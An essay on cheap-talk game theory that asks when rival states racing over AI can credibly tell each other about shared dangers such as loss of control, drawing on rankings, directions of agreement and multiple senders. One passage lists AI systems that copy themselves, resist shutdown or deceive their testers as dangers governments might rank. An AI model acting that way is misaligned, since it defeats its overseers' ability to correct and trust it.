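# Cheap talk on several issues: when rival states competing over AI can believe each other about shared dangers

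## Why a rival's costless statement is hard to believe on a single issue

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is costless to send, binds no one and can't be checked by the listener. Private assurances between governments are usually cheap talk. Suppose two states are racing for military and economic advantage in artificial intelligence, and both would suffer badly from a loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside the control of the people and states responsible for them. In a closed meeting, one tells the other that it takes this danger seriously, but it shares no test results, admits no inspectors and signs nothing. The other state must decide whether to believe it.

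The shared danger gives a state some reason to believe a rival's assurance, but the race gives it reason for doubt, because a listener that believes the assurance may slow down, and the speaker gains from that whether or not the assurance was sincere. By 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling had noted that costless messages work differently between partners than between opponents. According to *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), the cases in between, where the parties partly agree, prompted the model that most later work builds on. Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out that model in *Strategic Information Transmission* for a single speaker, a single listener and a single issue.

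### The Crawford and Sobel model

A sender who knows something speaks to a receiver, who then acts. In the simplest version, the sender learns a number t, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. (Theorists call t the "state" of the world, which has nothing to do with countries.) The sender then sends any message it likes. The receiver hears the message but never sees t, and chooses an action a, which is also a number.

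The receiver wants its action a to match the facts t. Its loss is (a − t)², so doubling the miss quadruples the loss. The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so the sender wants the action to be t + b. The sender's bias, b, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would want if it knew t. Both parties know b, but only the sender knows t. Talk is "cheap" in the formal sense that the message appears in neither loss formula.

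An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither party gains by changing its own behaviour. Here this means that the receiver reads each message correctly, given how the sender uses it, and that the sender, knowing how the receiver will react, sends the message whose result it likes best. The equilibrium is informative if different messages lead to different actions. Under full revelation the receiver learns t exactly. In a babbling equilibrium the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

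Full revelation fails for any positive b. If b = 0.1 and the receiver accepts exact reports at face value, a sender that knows t is 0.4 will report 0.5 and get the action it wants. A receiver that understands this will subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the sender does better by reporting 0.6, and the two sides never stop adjusting.

Vaguer messages can survive, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in the slides for *Comparative Cheap Talk*, work the same case through. Let the sender say only whether t lies below or above some cut x. On hearing "below", the receiver knows t is somewhere between 0 and x and does best to act at the middle, x/2. On hearing "above", it acts at (1 + x)/2. For the sender to speak truthfully on both sides of the cut, a sender sitting exactly at x must be indifferent between the two actions, so its preferred action, x + b, must lie halfway between them. Halfway is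 1/4 + x/2. Setting the two equal gives

x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 1/10, the cut falls at 3/10, and the receiver chooses 3/20 after hearing "below" and 13/20 after hearing "above". A sender at t = 3/10 wants 8/20, which is 5/20 from each action, so it is indifferent. A sender at t = 1/5 wants 6/20 and prefers 3/20 to 13/20, so it truthfully says "below". One at t = 2/5 wants 10/20 and prefers 13/20, so it truthfully says "above".

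The cut cannot sit at 1/2, where an unbiased sender would put it. If it did, the receiver would act at 1/4 or 3/4, and a sender at t = 0.45, which wants 0.55, would claim to be in the upper half because 3/4 is closer to what it wants. The bias pushes the cut down to 0.3, where no sender below it prefers to claim to be above it. The message "below" then narrows t to a range of width 0.3, while "above" leaves a range of width 0.7, so the receiver learns more from the statement that runs against the sender's bias.

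As b grows, the cut moves towards 0, reaching it at b = 1/4. Beyond that point, even a sender at t = 0 prefers to say "above". If b is 0.3, for example, that sender wants an action of 0.3. If the receiver believed the messages, "below" would lead to an action close to 0 and "above" to an action only a little over 1/2, which is nearer to 0.3. Every sender would therefore say "above", so the message gives the receiver no information and it acts at 1/2 whatever it hears.

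A smaller bias allows finer statements. Wolitzky derives the rule that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which limits how many can fit between 0 and 1. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general threshold, which puts the limit for three intervals at b = 1/12. That is why b = 1/10 allows only two. If b is 1/50, five intervals fit, with lengths 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model, under conditions more general than these, has this interval form. (A corrigendum by Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired faulty steps in one of the proofs and left the theorem standing.)

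The losses for b = 1/10 show how much is at stake for each side.

| What the receiver learns | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Whether t is below or above 3/10 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| t exactly (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.010 |

One credible distinction removes nearly two thirds of the receiver's loss. Perhaps surprisingly, the sender would also do best if the receiver knew everything, because the sender's bias adds b² to its own loss in every row and the receiver's ignorance adds more. The sender would gain by binding itself to tell the truth, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

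### Disbelief that sustains itself

Talk can fail even without a large bias, because babbling is an equilibrium at every value of b, including zero. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. So two states whose interests are close enough for useful talk may still learn nothing from each other, even though neither is making a mistake. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of laboratory work, that the usual techniques for discarding implausible equilibria do not rule this one out.

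Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium, partly because both parties prefer it in advance. Sobel (2007) lays out a later argument for the same choice in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*. It depends on whether the sender with the lowest t would like to reveal itself if it could. Under babbling with b = 1/10 it would, since the receiver acts at 1/2 and this sender wants only 1/10. It would much rather reveal itself and get an action of 0. When the sender can credibly say "below 3/10", the lowest sender gets 3/20, which is closer to 1/10 than 0 is, so it no longer wants to reveal itself. The argument is appealing because a confession against one's own bias is easy to believe. It still needs extra assumptions, for instance that a few speakers are simply honest, and Wolitzky considers it unsettled how few would be enough. For two governments with a long record of mutual suspicion,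 babbling seems a realistic starting point.

### Why states misstate their resolve

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard reason in international relations for doubting a rival's word. Fearon argues that states do not avoid destructive wars simply by telling each other what they would fight for because each has reason to misstate its resolve, meaning how much it would risk or sacrifice rather than concede. A state may exaggerate to win concessions, or conceal its strength so as not to lose a military advantage or look like the aggressor. In his model, one state may announce anything it likes before the other decides how much to take. If the amount taken depended on the announcement, every state, resolute or not, would make whichever announcement led the other to take least, so the announcement would reveal nothing. (Fearon proves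 this for equilibria in which the state doing the taking does not choose at random, and he allows that cheap talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining.) His example is from July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but this had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

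In Crawford and Sobel's terms, Fearon's announcing state fails the most basic test for meaningful cheap talk. Senders who know different things must want different actions from the receiver, and Fearon's senders all want the same action. Sobel's notes list this condition along with a second, that the sender and receiver have some common interest. Sobel remarks that "naively" the second condition rules out communication with enemies, but enemies on one issue need not be enemies on every issue.

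### Two states and two issues

An issue, or dimension, is a separate matter on which the sender knows something and the receiver chooses an action. The two states competing over AI face at least two such issues.

Issue 1 is the danger of losing control. The sender knows how grave that danger looks from inside its own laboratories, including what its systems have done in testing and which safeguards have failed. This gravity, t₁, runs from 0 (negligible) to 1 (grave). When the sender tells the other government "we take this seriously", it is claiming that t₁ is high. The receiver chooses a₁, the amount of caution it imposes on its own AI programme, and wants that caution to match the danger, since it too would suffer. The sender wants somewhat more caution than that, because the receiver's caution protects the sender and slows a competitor, while the receiver bears the burden. The sender therefore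 has a bias, b₁, even on the shared danger.

Issue 2 is competitive strength. The sender knows t₂, the strength of its position in the race, including its resolve. The receiver chooses a₂, how much to yield on contested matters such as chip exports or military deployments. The receiver would yield more to a strong rival than to a weak one, but at every level of strength the sender wants it to yield considerably more than it would, by a gap of b₂. A sender that would rather look weak, so that its rival relaxes, has a bias in the opposite direction, and the same arithmetic applies with the signs reversed.

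Suppose, for illustration, that b₁ is 1/10 and b₂ is 3/10. If the receiver treats the issues separately, the sender can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 3/10 but can say nothing credible about its own strength. A shared danger does not by itself make b₁ small, because two governments can fear the same accident and still disagree about how far one of them should slow down. If the sender wants the receiver to stop almost regardless of the danger, b₁ exceeds 1/4 and the sender can't say anything credible about the danger either. Much of the disagreement over whether to trust a rival's words on AI risk is about the size of b₁.

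The set-up is a small version of the one in Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007). Each side's total loss is the sum of its losses on the two issues, and the receiver can choose each action independently of the other. They chose the additive form so that neither party's preferences on one issue depend directly on what happens on the other. For now, t₁ and t₂ are also assumed to be unrelated, so learning about one reveals nothing about the other. That is a strong assumption for AI. A government that describes how its most capable systems misbehaved also discloses that it has such systems. When a statement on one issue lets the receiver infer something about another in this way, it may cancel any benefit of adding the second issue.

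There are four main positions on how a second issue affects a speaker's credibility. The first is that a listener can believe a state that ranks its concerns, because the state cannot exaggerate both issues when raising one means lowering the other. The second is that words are credible along a direction of agreement, a combination of issues on which sender and receiver want the same action, especially if the receiver can also hear a second speaker. The third, from work on bargaining, is that even a private demand can be informative, because a state that makes a false demand on one issue may forfeit something it wants more on another. The fourth, sceptical position is that spillover between issues usually prevents frank talk, because a rival that spoke frankly about the shared danger would give away too much about its strength.

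## The case that a state can be believed when it ranks its concerns

Suppose a government tells a rival that it worries more about losing control of its AI systems than about terrorists getting hold of them. This is a comparative statement, because it ranks the two issues instead of describing how serious one of them is. A rival that believes this statement will take more care over losing control and less over terrorists, so a government that wanted more care on both gains on one issue and loses on the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's 2007 model shows that such statements can be credible even when a government's bias is too large for it to say anything credible about either issue alone.

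### Why a ranking leaves nothing to exaggerate

Their basic result, Theorem 1, needs two conditions. The first is symmetry, which means that each party's losses take the same form on every issue and that, before anyone speaks, the receiver has no reason to expect one issue to be more serious than another. The issues may be correlated, as long as the correlation doesn't favour one of them.

The other condition is supermodularity, which both parties' preferences must satisfy. Write u(t, a) for a party's payoff when the facts are t and the action is a. Preferences are supermodular if, for any two actions with a greater than a′, the difference

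u(t, a) − u(t, a′)

rises, or at least never falls, as t rises. If t is the gravity of a danger and a is the receiver's caution, this means that extra caution is worth more when the danger is graver. The two parties can disagree wildly about how much caution is right. They only have to agree that a graver danger calls for more of it. The squared losses of the Crawford and Sobel model pass the test at any bias: the sender's gain from moving the receiver from a′ to a grows with t at the rate 2(a − a′), and b doesn't appear in that rate.

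The proof begins with the receiver. If it believes the ranking, it thinks the top-ranked issue is probably graver than the bottom-ranked one, so it takes a higher action there. Call the two actions H and L. Now take a sender that knows one issue is graver than the other. Misreporting would swap the actions, giving H to the milder issue and L to the graver one. By supermodularity the move from L to H is worth at least as much to the sender on the graver issue, so the swap can't help it. With more than two issues the same argument settles the bottom place first, then the next one up, until the whole ranking is truthful. (Babbling remains an equilibrium here too.)

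An example with two independent issues, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, shows how much a ranking helps the receiver. Before anyone speaks, the receiver's best estimate of each issue is 1/2. On hearing "issue 1 is higher", it raises its estimate of issue 1 to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, and lowers its estimate of issue 2 to 1/3. The variance on each issue, which is also the receiver's expected loss, falls by one third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

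Let t be the graver issue, s the milder one and b the sender's bias on both. The sender's loss from lying minus its loss from telling the truth is

2(2/3 − 1/3)(t − s),

which is positive whenever t exceeds s. The bias has cancelled out. Take an absurd case, b = 10, with t = 0.8 and s = 0.3. The sender would like actions of 10.8 and 10.3, far beyond anything the receiver would do. Telling the truth costs it 202.02 and inverting the ranking costs it 202.35. It is miserable either way, but it is less miserable when the higher action goes to the graver issue.

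When the bias is small, reporting on each issue separately is better for the receiver than ranking the issues. With a bias of 1/10 on each issue, separate reports of whether each is above or below a cutoff leave the receiver an expected loss of 0.031 per issue, against 0.056 with the ranking. The ranking does better once the bias passes about 0.19, and it still works above 1/4, where separate reports fail. So rankings matter most between parties that disagree strongly on each individual issue.

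### What a longer ranking reveals

Theorem 2 shows that as the number of independent issues grows, a complete ranking comes to reveal almost everything, because an issue's place in a long list closely indicates its value, much as a student's rank in a very large class is a good guide to ability. In the uniform case with N issues, the receiver estimates the value of the jth issue from the bottom as j/(N + 1), and its average loss per issue is 1/(6(N + 1)).

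| Issues ranked | Receiver's estimates, highest to lowest | Average loss per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ranking possible) | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 5/6, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.028 |
| 9 | 9/10 down to 1/10 | 0.017 |

With five issues the ranking beats separate reports even at a bias of 1/10.

This depends on the issues being independent, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh give an exception. If each stock's value is the sum of a market-wide component and a component of its own, an analyst who ranks a great many stocks reveals every individual component but not the state of the market. Something similar seems likely for AI. If a government's systems are far more capable than its rival believes, all the dangers they pose may be graver, but the government would rank them the same way if all were mild. The rival would learn which dangers frighten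 the government most, but not whether it is frightened at all.

A sender may also prefer to give only a partial ranking. In one of their examples, a professor recommends students to an employer, who hires anyone with an expected quality above 3/5. With three students, a full ranking gives estimates of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the employer hires one. If the professor names the best two without ranking them, each has an expected quality of 5/8 and the employer hires both. A government that wants its rival to act on several dangers, each of which the rival either acts on or doesn't, has the same reason to name its two main worries without ranking them.

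### Issues that are not alike

Real issues are rarely symmetric. Theorem 3 shows that, with two issues and apart from exceptional cases, a credible comparison is still possible if the asymmetry in biases, weights or prior expectations is small enough, though the comparison has to be adjusted for the asymmetry.

Take the danger of losing control, with b₁ = 1/10, and competitive strength, with b₂ = 3/10, and keep the two unrelated for now. A plain ranking fails because a sender whose two numbers are equal would rather raise the receiver's estimate of its strength, where its bias is larger. A handicap restores the balance. The sender names the danger only if t₁ exceeds t₂ by more than a margin c, and otherwise names its strength. With uniform issues and equal weights, Chakraborty and Harbaugh's condition for the margin is

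c(1 + 3c − c²) / [3(1 + 2c − c²)] = b₂ − b₁,

which has a solution as long as the gap between the biases is below 1/2. Here the gap is 1/5 and c is about 0.47. The sender names the danger only about one time in seven, but when it does, the receiver's estimate of the danger jumps from 0.50 to 0.82 and its estimate of the sender's strength drops to 0.18. When the sender names its strength instead, the estimates barely move, to 0.45 for the danger and 0.55 for strength. It makes no difference whether the sender applies the margin or the receiver simply takes a plain ranking with a grain of salt.

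The formula depends only on the gap between the biases, not on their size. With a bias on the danger of just 1/10, the receiver would do better to hear about the danger alone, because its total loss over both issues would be 0.114, against 0.133 with the handicapped ranking and 0.167 with no talk. If the biases were 3/10 and 1/2, the sender could say nothing credible about either issue alone, but the ranking would still reduce the loss to 0.133.

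An extreme bias on one issue can help a sender be believed on another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh work out a case with a bias of 1/4 on one issue, just enough to prevent credible communication on that issue alone, and a bias of 1 on the other. One message leads to estimates of 0.11 on the first issue and 0.54 on the second, and the other leads to 0.61 and 0.49. The sender cares so much about the second issue that a fall of 0.05 there offsets a rise of 0.50 on the first. If a government desperately wants to look strong, a small admission of weakness could therefore make a large claim about danger believable.

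Differences in how much the sender's loss on each issue counts do more to undermine a credible comparison as the biases grow. With a shared bias of 1/2, a credible comparison exists if neither issue weighs more than three times as much as the other. With a shared bias of 1, the limit falls to five thirds. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also acknowledge the economists Levy and Razin's finding that a large enough bias can rule out informative talk altogether when issues are both asymmetric and correlated.

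Theorem 4 shows that if there are enough independent issues, and the biases, weights and distributions stay within fixed bounds, some pair of issues must be similar enough to compare. With a bias of 1 on every issue and weights that differ by at most a factor of ten, six issues are enough. The bounds are necessary because if each new issue weighs less than three fifths as much as the one before, no number of issues will produce a comparable pair. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a liberal and a conservative who disagree about everything but can still communicate meaningfully if they have enough issues to discuss. For two governments, this is an argument for a broad agenda, but the theorem guarantees only that some pair of issues will be comparable, and that pair might have nothing to do with AI, such as two fishing disputes.

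Asymmetry also arises when the receiver has its own information, as governments do through their intelligence services. A professor may rank the weaker of two students higher if she expects the stronger one to interview well and get a job anyway. Similarly, a government may not rank a danger first if it expects its rival's spies to have found it already. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report that a ranking with just two categories remains credible in this situation if there are enough issues.

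### A sender that wants the same thing whatever the facts

In the models so far, a sender that knows of a graver danger wants more caution. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), instead consider a sender with state-independent preferences, meaning that its payoff depends only on the receiver's estimates and never on the truth. The receiver knows exactly what that payoff is. On a single issue, a sender that always wanted a higher estimate would be no more believable than Fearon's announcing state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that on two or more issues, the sender can always make some credible comparison, however lopsided its interests.

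Suppose a government wants its rival to think that it is strong and that the danger of losing control is grave, but cares four times as much about looking strong. Its payoff is a₁ + 4a₂, where a₁ is the rival's estimate of the danger and a₂ is the rival's estimate of the government's strength. The rival can't believe a plain ranking, because the government would always say "strength is higher". If believed, that message would produce estimates of 1/3 for danger and 2/3 for strength, a payoff of 3, while "danger is higher" would reverse the estimates and produce a payoff of 2.

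The possible facts can be drawn as a square, with the danger on one axis and strength on the other. A line through the centre divides the facts that go with one message from those that go with the other. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two messages, so the difference between their payoffs changes sign. Because that difference changes smoothly as the line turns, it must be zero at some angle, and there the sender gains nothing by lying. (In more than two dimensions, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology gives the same result.) With weights of four to one, the government should name the danger when t₁ is above 0.32 + 0.36t₂.

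| What the government says | Estimate of danger | Estimate of strength | Payoff (a₁ + 4a₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is higher, after allowing for the slant | 0.74 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| Strength is higher, after allowing for the slant | 0.26 | 0.56 | 2.5 |

The receiver learns a lot about the issue the sender cares less about and little about the one it cares more about. As the sender's weight on strength grows without limit, the message comes to reveal whether the danger is above or below 1/2 and almost nothing about strength.

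The same method works for a government that wants to look both strong and safe, with payoff 4a₂ − a₁. Its credible messages must then raise both estimates or lower both. It can claim to be strong (0.56) if it also admits to a grave danger (0.74), or play down the danger (0.26) and accept looking weaker (0.44). In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a political campaign can praise its candidate only by letting the opponent look better too.

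The weakness of this result is that the sender is exactly indifferent between its messages and so, as *Robust Communication* (2025) points out, has no incentive to be honest. Suppose the receiver knows only that the weight on strength is somewhere between 3.9 and 4.1. A sender with a weight of 4.05 would always say "strength" and one with 3.95 would always say "danger", whatever the facts, so the message would depend only on the sender's weight and reveal nothing about either issue. Changing the angle of the line doesn't help, because almost every possible sender would still strictly prefer one of the messages.

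In an appendix, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that if the sender has one of a few possible motives, a credible comparison exists as long as there are more issues than motives. Talk also generally remains credible if one motive is very likely and a few others are remote possibilities. For one standard form of loss, they show that when a sender's wishes do depend on the facts, its incentive to lie shrinks towards zero as its biases grow very large, so a tiny penalty for lying would keep it honest. None of these results covers a government whose priorities its rival can estimate only roughly, which I would guess is the usual case.

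For AI, much depends on whether the sender fears losing control. A government with that fear wants its rival to be more careful when the danger is graver, so it strictly prefers to rank the two issues truthfully except when they are almost tied. Small errors in the receiver's beliefs about its priorities then do limited damage. A government that wants its rival to slow down, regardless of the danger, is in the same position as the 2010 sender, and the receiver must know its priorities precisely to learn anything.

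### When the listener can refuse everything

A ranking can also be unreliable even when sender and receiver agree about which option is better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can reject them all. Each project is worth the same to both of them. Their only difference is that rejecting every project is worth something to the decision-maker and nothing to the adviser.

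Their opening example applies easily to two governments. Suppose a joint test of methods for shutting down AI systems is worth either 1 or 7 to both sides, and a hotline for AI accidents is worth either 4 or 6. Each measure's two values are equally likely, and only the sender knows the actual ones. Suppose also that the sender always recommends the better measure. If it recommends the test, the receiver can infer that the test is worth 7. If it recommends the hotline, the receiver can infer that the test is worth 1 and the hotline 4 or 6, or 5 on average. As long as refusing both is worth no more than 5 to the receiver, it accepts either recommendation and the sender has no reason to lie.

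If refusal is worth 5.25, the receiver would accept the joint test but refuse the hotline. A sender that knows the test is worth 1 and the hotline 4 would therefore recommend the test, since it prefers a poor measure to none. Che and colleagues call this pandering. In equilibrium, the sender panders 40 per cent of the time when the values are 1 and 4. The hotline is then worth 5.25 on average when the sender recommends it, so the receiver is willing to accept it. The receiver accepts it one time in four, which makes the sender indifferent between a certain 1 and a one-in-four chance of 4. If refusal is worth more than 5.5, the receiver refuses everything.

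The sender panders towards the joint test even though the hotline has the higher average value, 5 against 4. The receiver judges a measure by its expected value once the sender has ranked it first, and the test looks better by this standard because its value can be higher. A better alternative can also leave the receiver worse off. When the value of refusal rises from 5 to 5.5, the receiver's expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.5 because the sender panders more. Che and colleagues find the same three ranges in their general model. The sender ranks truthfully when refusal is unattractive and panders when it is moderately attractive, and talk is no longer useful when refusal is more attractive than that.

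The pandering objection doesn't overturn Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem, because the theorem assumes symmetric issues and pandering needs options that look different to the listener. But governments' options nearly always look different, and either government can refuse them all and keep racing. The objection also has some laboratory support. In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2018) found that even experts whom listeners knew to be unbiased recommended the action the listener already favoured, and that listeners discounted the advice. Recommendations did persuade when payoffs were symmetric enough.

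A government that badly wants some agreement on AI is likely to put first whichever danger its rival already takes most seriously, so the rival should discount that ranking. A ranking that goes against the rival's expectations is better evidence, because the government risks a refusal by giving it.

### What a ranking of AI concerns would have to compare

A state might rank loss of control, misuse of AI by terrorists, and export controls on chips. Chakraborty and Harbaugh write about professors, stock analysts and lobbyists, so applying their conditions to rival states involves some guesswork about the states' biases.

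Loss of control and terrorist misuse both seem to pass the test of supermodularity, because the graver either danger is, the more caution both governments want from the receiver. But the sender's bias is probably larger for loss of control. Caution about that danger could mean training less capable systems or training them more slowly, which a competitor would like its rival to do. Caution about terrorists could mean screening users or guarding models against theft, which slows a rival much less. A receiver would therefore expect the sender to overstate loss of control more than terrorist misuse.

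With a gap of 1/5 between the two biases, the earlier arithmetic applies with the roles changed. Loss of control is the issue with the larger bias, so the receiver expects to hear "loss of control worries us more", and that message raises its estimate of the danger only from 0.50 to 0.55. "Terrorists worry us more" would raise its estimate of the terrorist danger to 0.82. A sender's concern about loss of control is far more believable when the sender ranks it above its own strength, as in the earlier example, because the sender then gives up something it wants more.

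Export controls are harder to fit into this argument. Suppose the sender is the target of the controls and knows how much they hurt. The more they hurt, the more it wants them relaxed. But if the receiver imposed them to slow the sender down, evidence that they hurt is a reason to keep them. The two then want opposite responses to the same news, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh say that a ranking isn't credible where the parties don't share the complementarity. The sender would hide which control hurts it most. If the receiver instead holds the controls as a bargaining chip, it might relax the most painful ones first in return for something, and the sender could rank the controls honestly. So the receiver's purpose matters as much as the sender's honesty, and the sender may not know that purpose.

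A state's ranking of dangers is probably most credible when the dangers are of a similar kind. Chakraborty and Harbaugh observe that when a professor is known to favour students from one field, comparisons between fields are suspect but rankings within a field remain credible. Two governments might likewise rank several ways of losing control of AI, such as systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown or deceive their testers, with roughly the same bias on each. Each side could use the other's ranking to decide where to direct its safety research. It would learn much less about how grave the other side thinks the dangers are overall, because a common factor, such as the capability of the other side's best systems, could raise all of them together without changing their order.

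## The case that a state can be believed where interests coincide, above all if a second speaker is heard

A ranking shows the receiver the order of a government's concerns but seldom their exact size. The receiver can learn more about size from matters on which both want the same response, because there the sender has no reason to distort its report. With one speaker, the receiver learns only part of the information. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) showed that with two speakers and more than one issue, the receiver can in nearly every case learn everything, "even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large".

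### One sender with no bias on one issue

Return to the government that speaks about the danger of losing control (issue 1) and its own competitive strength (issue 2), but suppose that it wants exactly as much caution from its rival as the danger warrants. Then b₁ is zero and its whole bias lies on issue 2. Its loss is

(a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂ − b₂)².

If the government reports only on the danger and the issues are independent, the rival learns nothing about strength and keeps a₂ at 1/2. The message then affects only the first term of the government's loss, which is smallest when a₁ equals t₁, so the government does best by reporting t₁ exactly. This holds for any value of b₂. The rival's expected loss over both issues falls from 0.167 to 0.083, and the remaining loss comes from its ignorance about strength.

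Even a government biased on both issues agrees with its rival about one combination of them. With the earlier biases of 1/10 and 3/10, it wants 3a₁ − a₂ to equal 3(t₁ + 1/10) − (t₂ + 3/10). The biases cancel, leaving 3t₁ − t₂, which the rival also wants.

When the two biases are equal, the direction of agreement is the difference t₁ − t₂, and the sender can report it exactly if the issues are uniformly distributed. A receiver that hears a difference of D does best to set a₁ at (1 + D)/2 and a₂ at (1 − D)/2. The two actions always add up to 1, so no report can raise both, and the sender gains nothing from reporting a false D. The receiver's loss is 0.083, compared with 0.111 when the sender only says which issue is higher.

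A direction of agreement helps only if the rival's response also stays on it. With biases of 1/10 and 3/10, such a direction exists, but the exact report still fails. A rival that hears "3t₁ − t₂ is 1" has a best guess of 1/2 for both issues. If it hears 1.3, its guess for the danger rises to 0.6 while its guess for strength stays at 1/2. The sender is in effect moving only the rival's caution, where it has a bias, so it will overstate.

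### Two senders with different biases

In Battaglini's model, two senders who both know the facts report to the receiver at the same time, and the receiver then acts. The facts can be any numbers, with no upper or lower limit. A 1999 draft of Battaglini's paper gives the full reasoning.

An outcome can be described by how far the receiver's action is from what the facts warrant on each issue, so the receiver's ideal outcome is (0, 0). In this example, the government's ideal is (0, 3), which means it wants the right amount of caution and 3 units too much concession. The other sender is an outside evaluator, a body that tests AI systems. Its ideal is (4, 0), so it wants 4 units too much caution and the right amount of concession.

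The receiver believes each sender only on the issue where that sender agrees with it. It takes the government's word on the danger and the evaluator's word on the government's strength, and it ignores everything else. If both tell the truth, the outcome is (0, 0), which is 3 units from the government's ideal. If the government overstates the danger by d, the outcome becomes (d, 0) and the distance grows from 3 to

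√(9 + d²).

A lie of 1 about the danger increases the distance between the outcome and the government's ideal from 3 to 3.16, and a lie of 4 increases it to 5. The increase is the same whether the government overstates or understates the danger. The government wants to change the outcome on issue 2, but the receiver ignores what it says about that issue. Likewise, a lie of d about strength increases the evaluator's distance from 4 to √(16 + d²).

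Counterintuitively, the receiver should ignore the evaluator's warnings about danger and believe what it says about the strength of the government's AI. Battaglini opens with the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter limits talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents about jobs. Read strictly, his model implies that the House would have learned more by asking the car industry about health and the environmentalists about jobs.

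Both senders would prefer some outcomes to the truthful one. One is (1, 1), which is 2.24 from the government's ideal and 3.16 from the evaluator's. They could reach it if each agreed to overstate by 1 on the issue where the receiver believes it. But if the evaluator overstates as agreed, the government does better by telling the truth, because the outcome is then (0, 1), only 2 from its ideal. The evaluator likewise does better by telling the truth if the government overstates. Battaglini proves that with squared losses no such agreement is stable, so the result still holds if the senders talk beforehand.

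### The construction when biases are tilted

Biases rarely match the issues this neatly. Suppose the government's ideal is (1, 2), so it wants somewhat too much caution and a good deal too much concession. The evaluator works in the same country and shares some of its ambitions, so its ideal is (2, 1).

The government is indifferent between all the outcomes on the circle around its ideal, (1, 2), that passes through (0, 0). The circle's tangent at (0, 0) is the line x + 2y = 0, and (0, 0) is the point on that line closest to the government's ideal. If the government could move the outcome only along this tangent, it would therefore leave it at (0, 0). The same holds for the evaluator along its own tangent, 2x + y = 0.

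The receiver can choose its questions so that each sender can only move the outcome along its own tangent. It asks the government for 2t₁ + t₂ and the evaluator for t₁ + 2t₂, and solves the two equations. If the facts are (4, 1), truthful reports are 9 and 6, and the receiver recovers 4 and 1. If the government says 12 instead, the receiver calculates (6, 0), so it is 2 units too cautious and concedes 1 unit too little. The outcome (2, −1) is 3.16 from the government's ideal, compared with 2.24 if the government had told the truth. An evaluator that says 9 instead of 6 suffers the same loss.

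The government would like the receiver to act as though 2t₁ + t₂ were 4 units higher, and it would exaggerate if it were the only speaker. It tells the truth here because the evaluator's report has already fixed t₁ + 2t₂, so any exaggeration that gains caution must lose concessions. A second speaker can thus make the first one believable as well as adding information of its own.

Pacts are a greater worry with these tilted biases. Battaglini's proof still applies, but it covers only pacts that nobody can enforce. If both senders overstate by 3, they reach (1, 1), which is 1 unit from each sender's ideal. A government that expects the evaluator to keep to the pact can cheat, but this only reduces its distance from its ideal from 1 to 0.89. Two bodies that deal with each other every year, or that answer to the same minister, could easily give up such a small gain.

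The construction fails when the two ideals lie on one line through (0, 0), such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), or (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The tangents then coincide, so the receiver would ask both senders for the same sum, t₁ + 2t₂, and have one equation for two unknowns. The problem is then reduced to a single issue, and the receiver needs another method. If both senders want to exaggerate upwards, the receiver can believe the lower claim, because one sender exaggerating alone then changes nothing. But both senders can exaggerate together at no risk to either. If they want to exaggerate in opposite directions, Battaglini finds that truthful equilibria exist when the range of possible facts is wide enough. He considers them implausible because they depend on contrived reactions to disagreement and break down once the senders sometimes make mistakes.

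### Why distance drops out, and how it can return

The construction depends only on the direction of each bias, not its size. A government with its ideal at (0, 300) has the same tangent as one at (0, 3), and a lie of size d adds d² to its squared loss in both cases. Battaglini used this to address a puzzle about the US Congress. Single-issue models implied that a legislature learns little from committees whose views are far from its own, yet political scientists had found that a sizeable share of committees hold such views. With several issues, extreme committees can still inform the legislature if their biases point in different directions. He adds that full revelation rests on simplifying assumptions and should not be expected to hold exactly.

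But the receiver has to know those directions. Suppose it thinks the government's ideal is (0, 3) when it is really (0.3, 3). The government will then overstate the danger by 0.3, and the receiver will accept it. If the ideal is (3, 30), in the same direction but ten times further out, the government will overstate the danger by 3. So distance matters after all if the receiver is even slightly wrong about the direction. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, note that Battaglini's construction breaks down when the receiver is unsure of the directions. A government trying to work out what a rival, or a rival's testing laboratory, wants surely faces that uncertainty.

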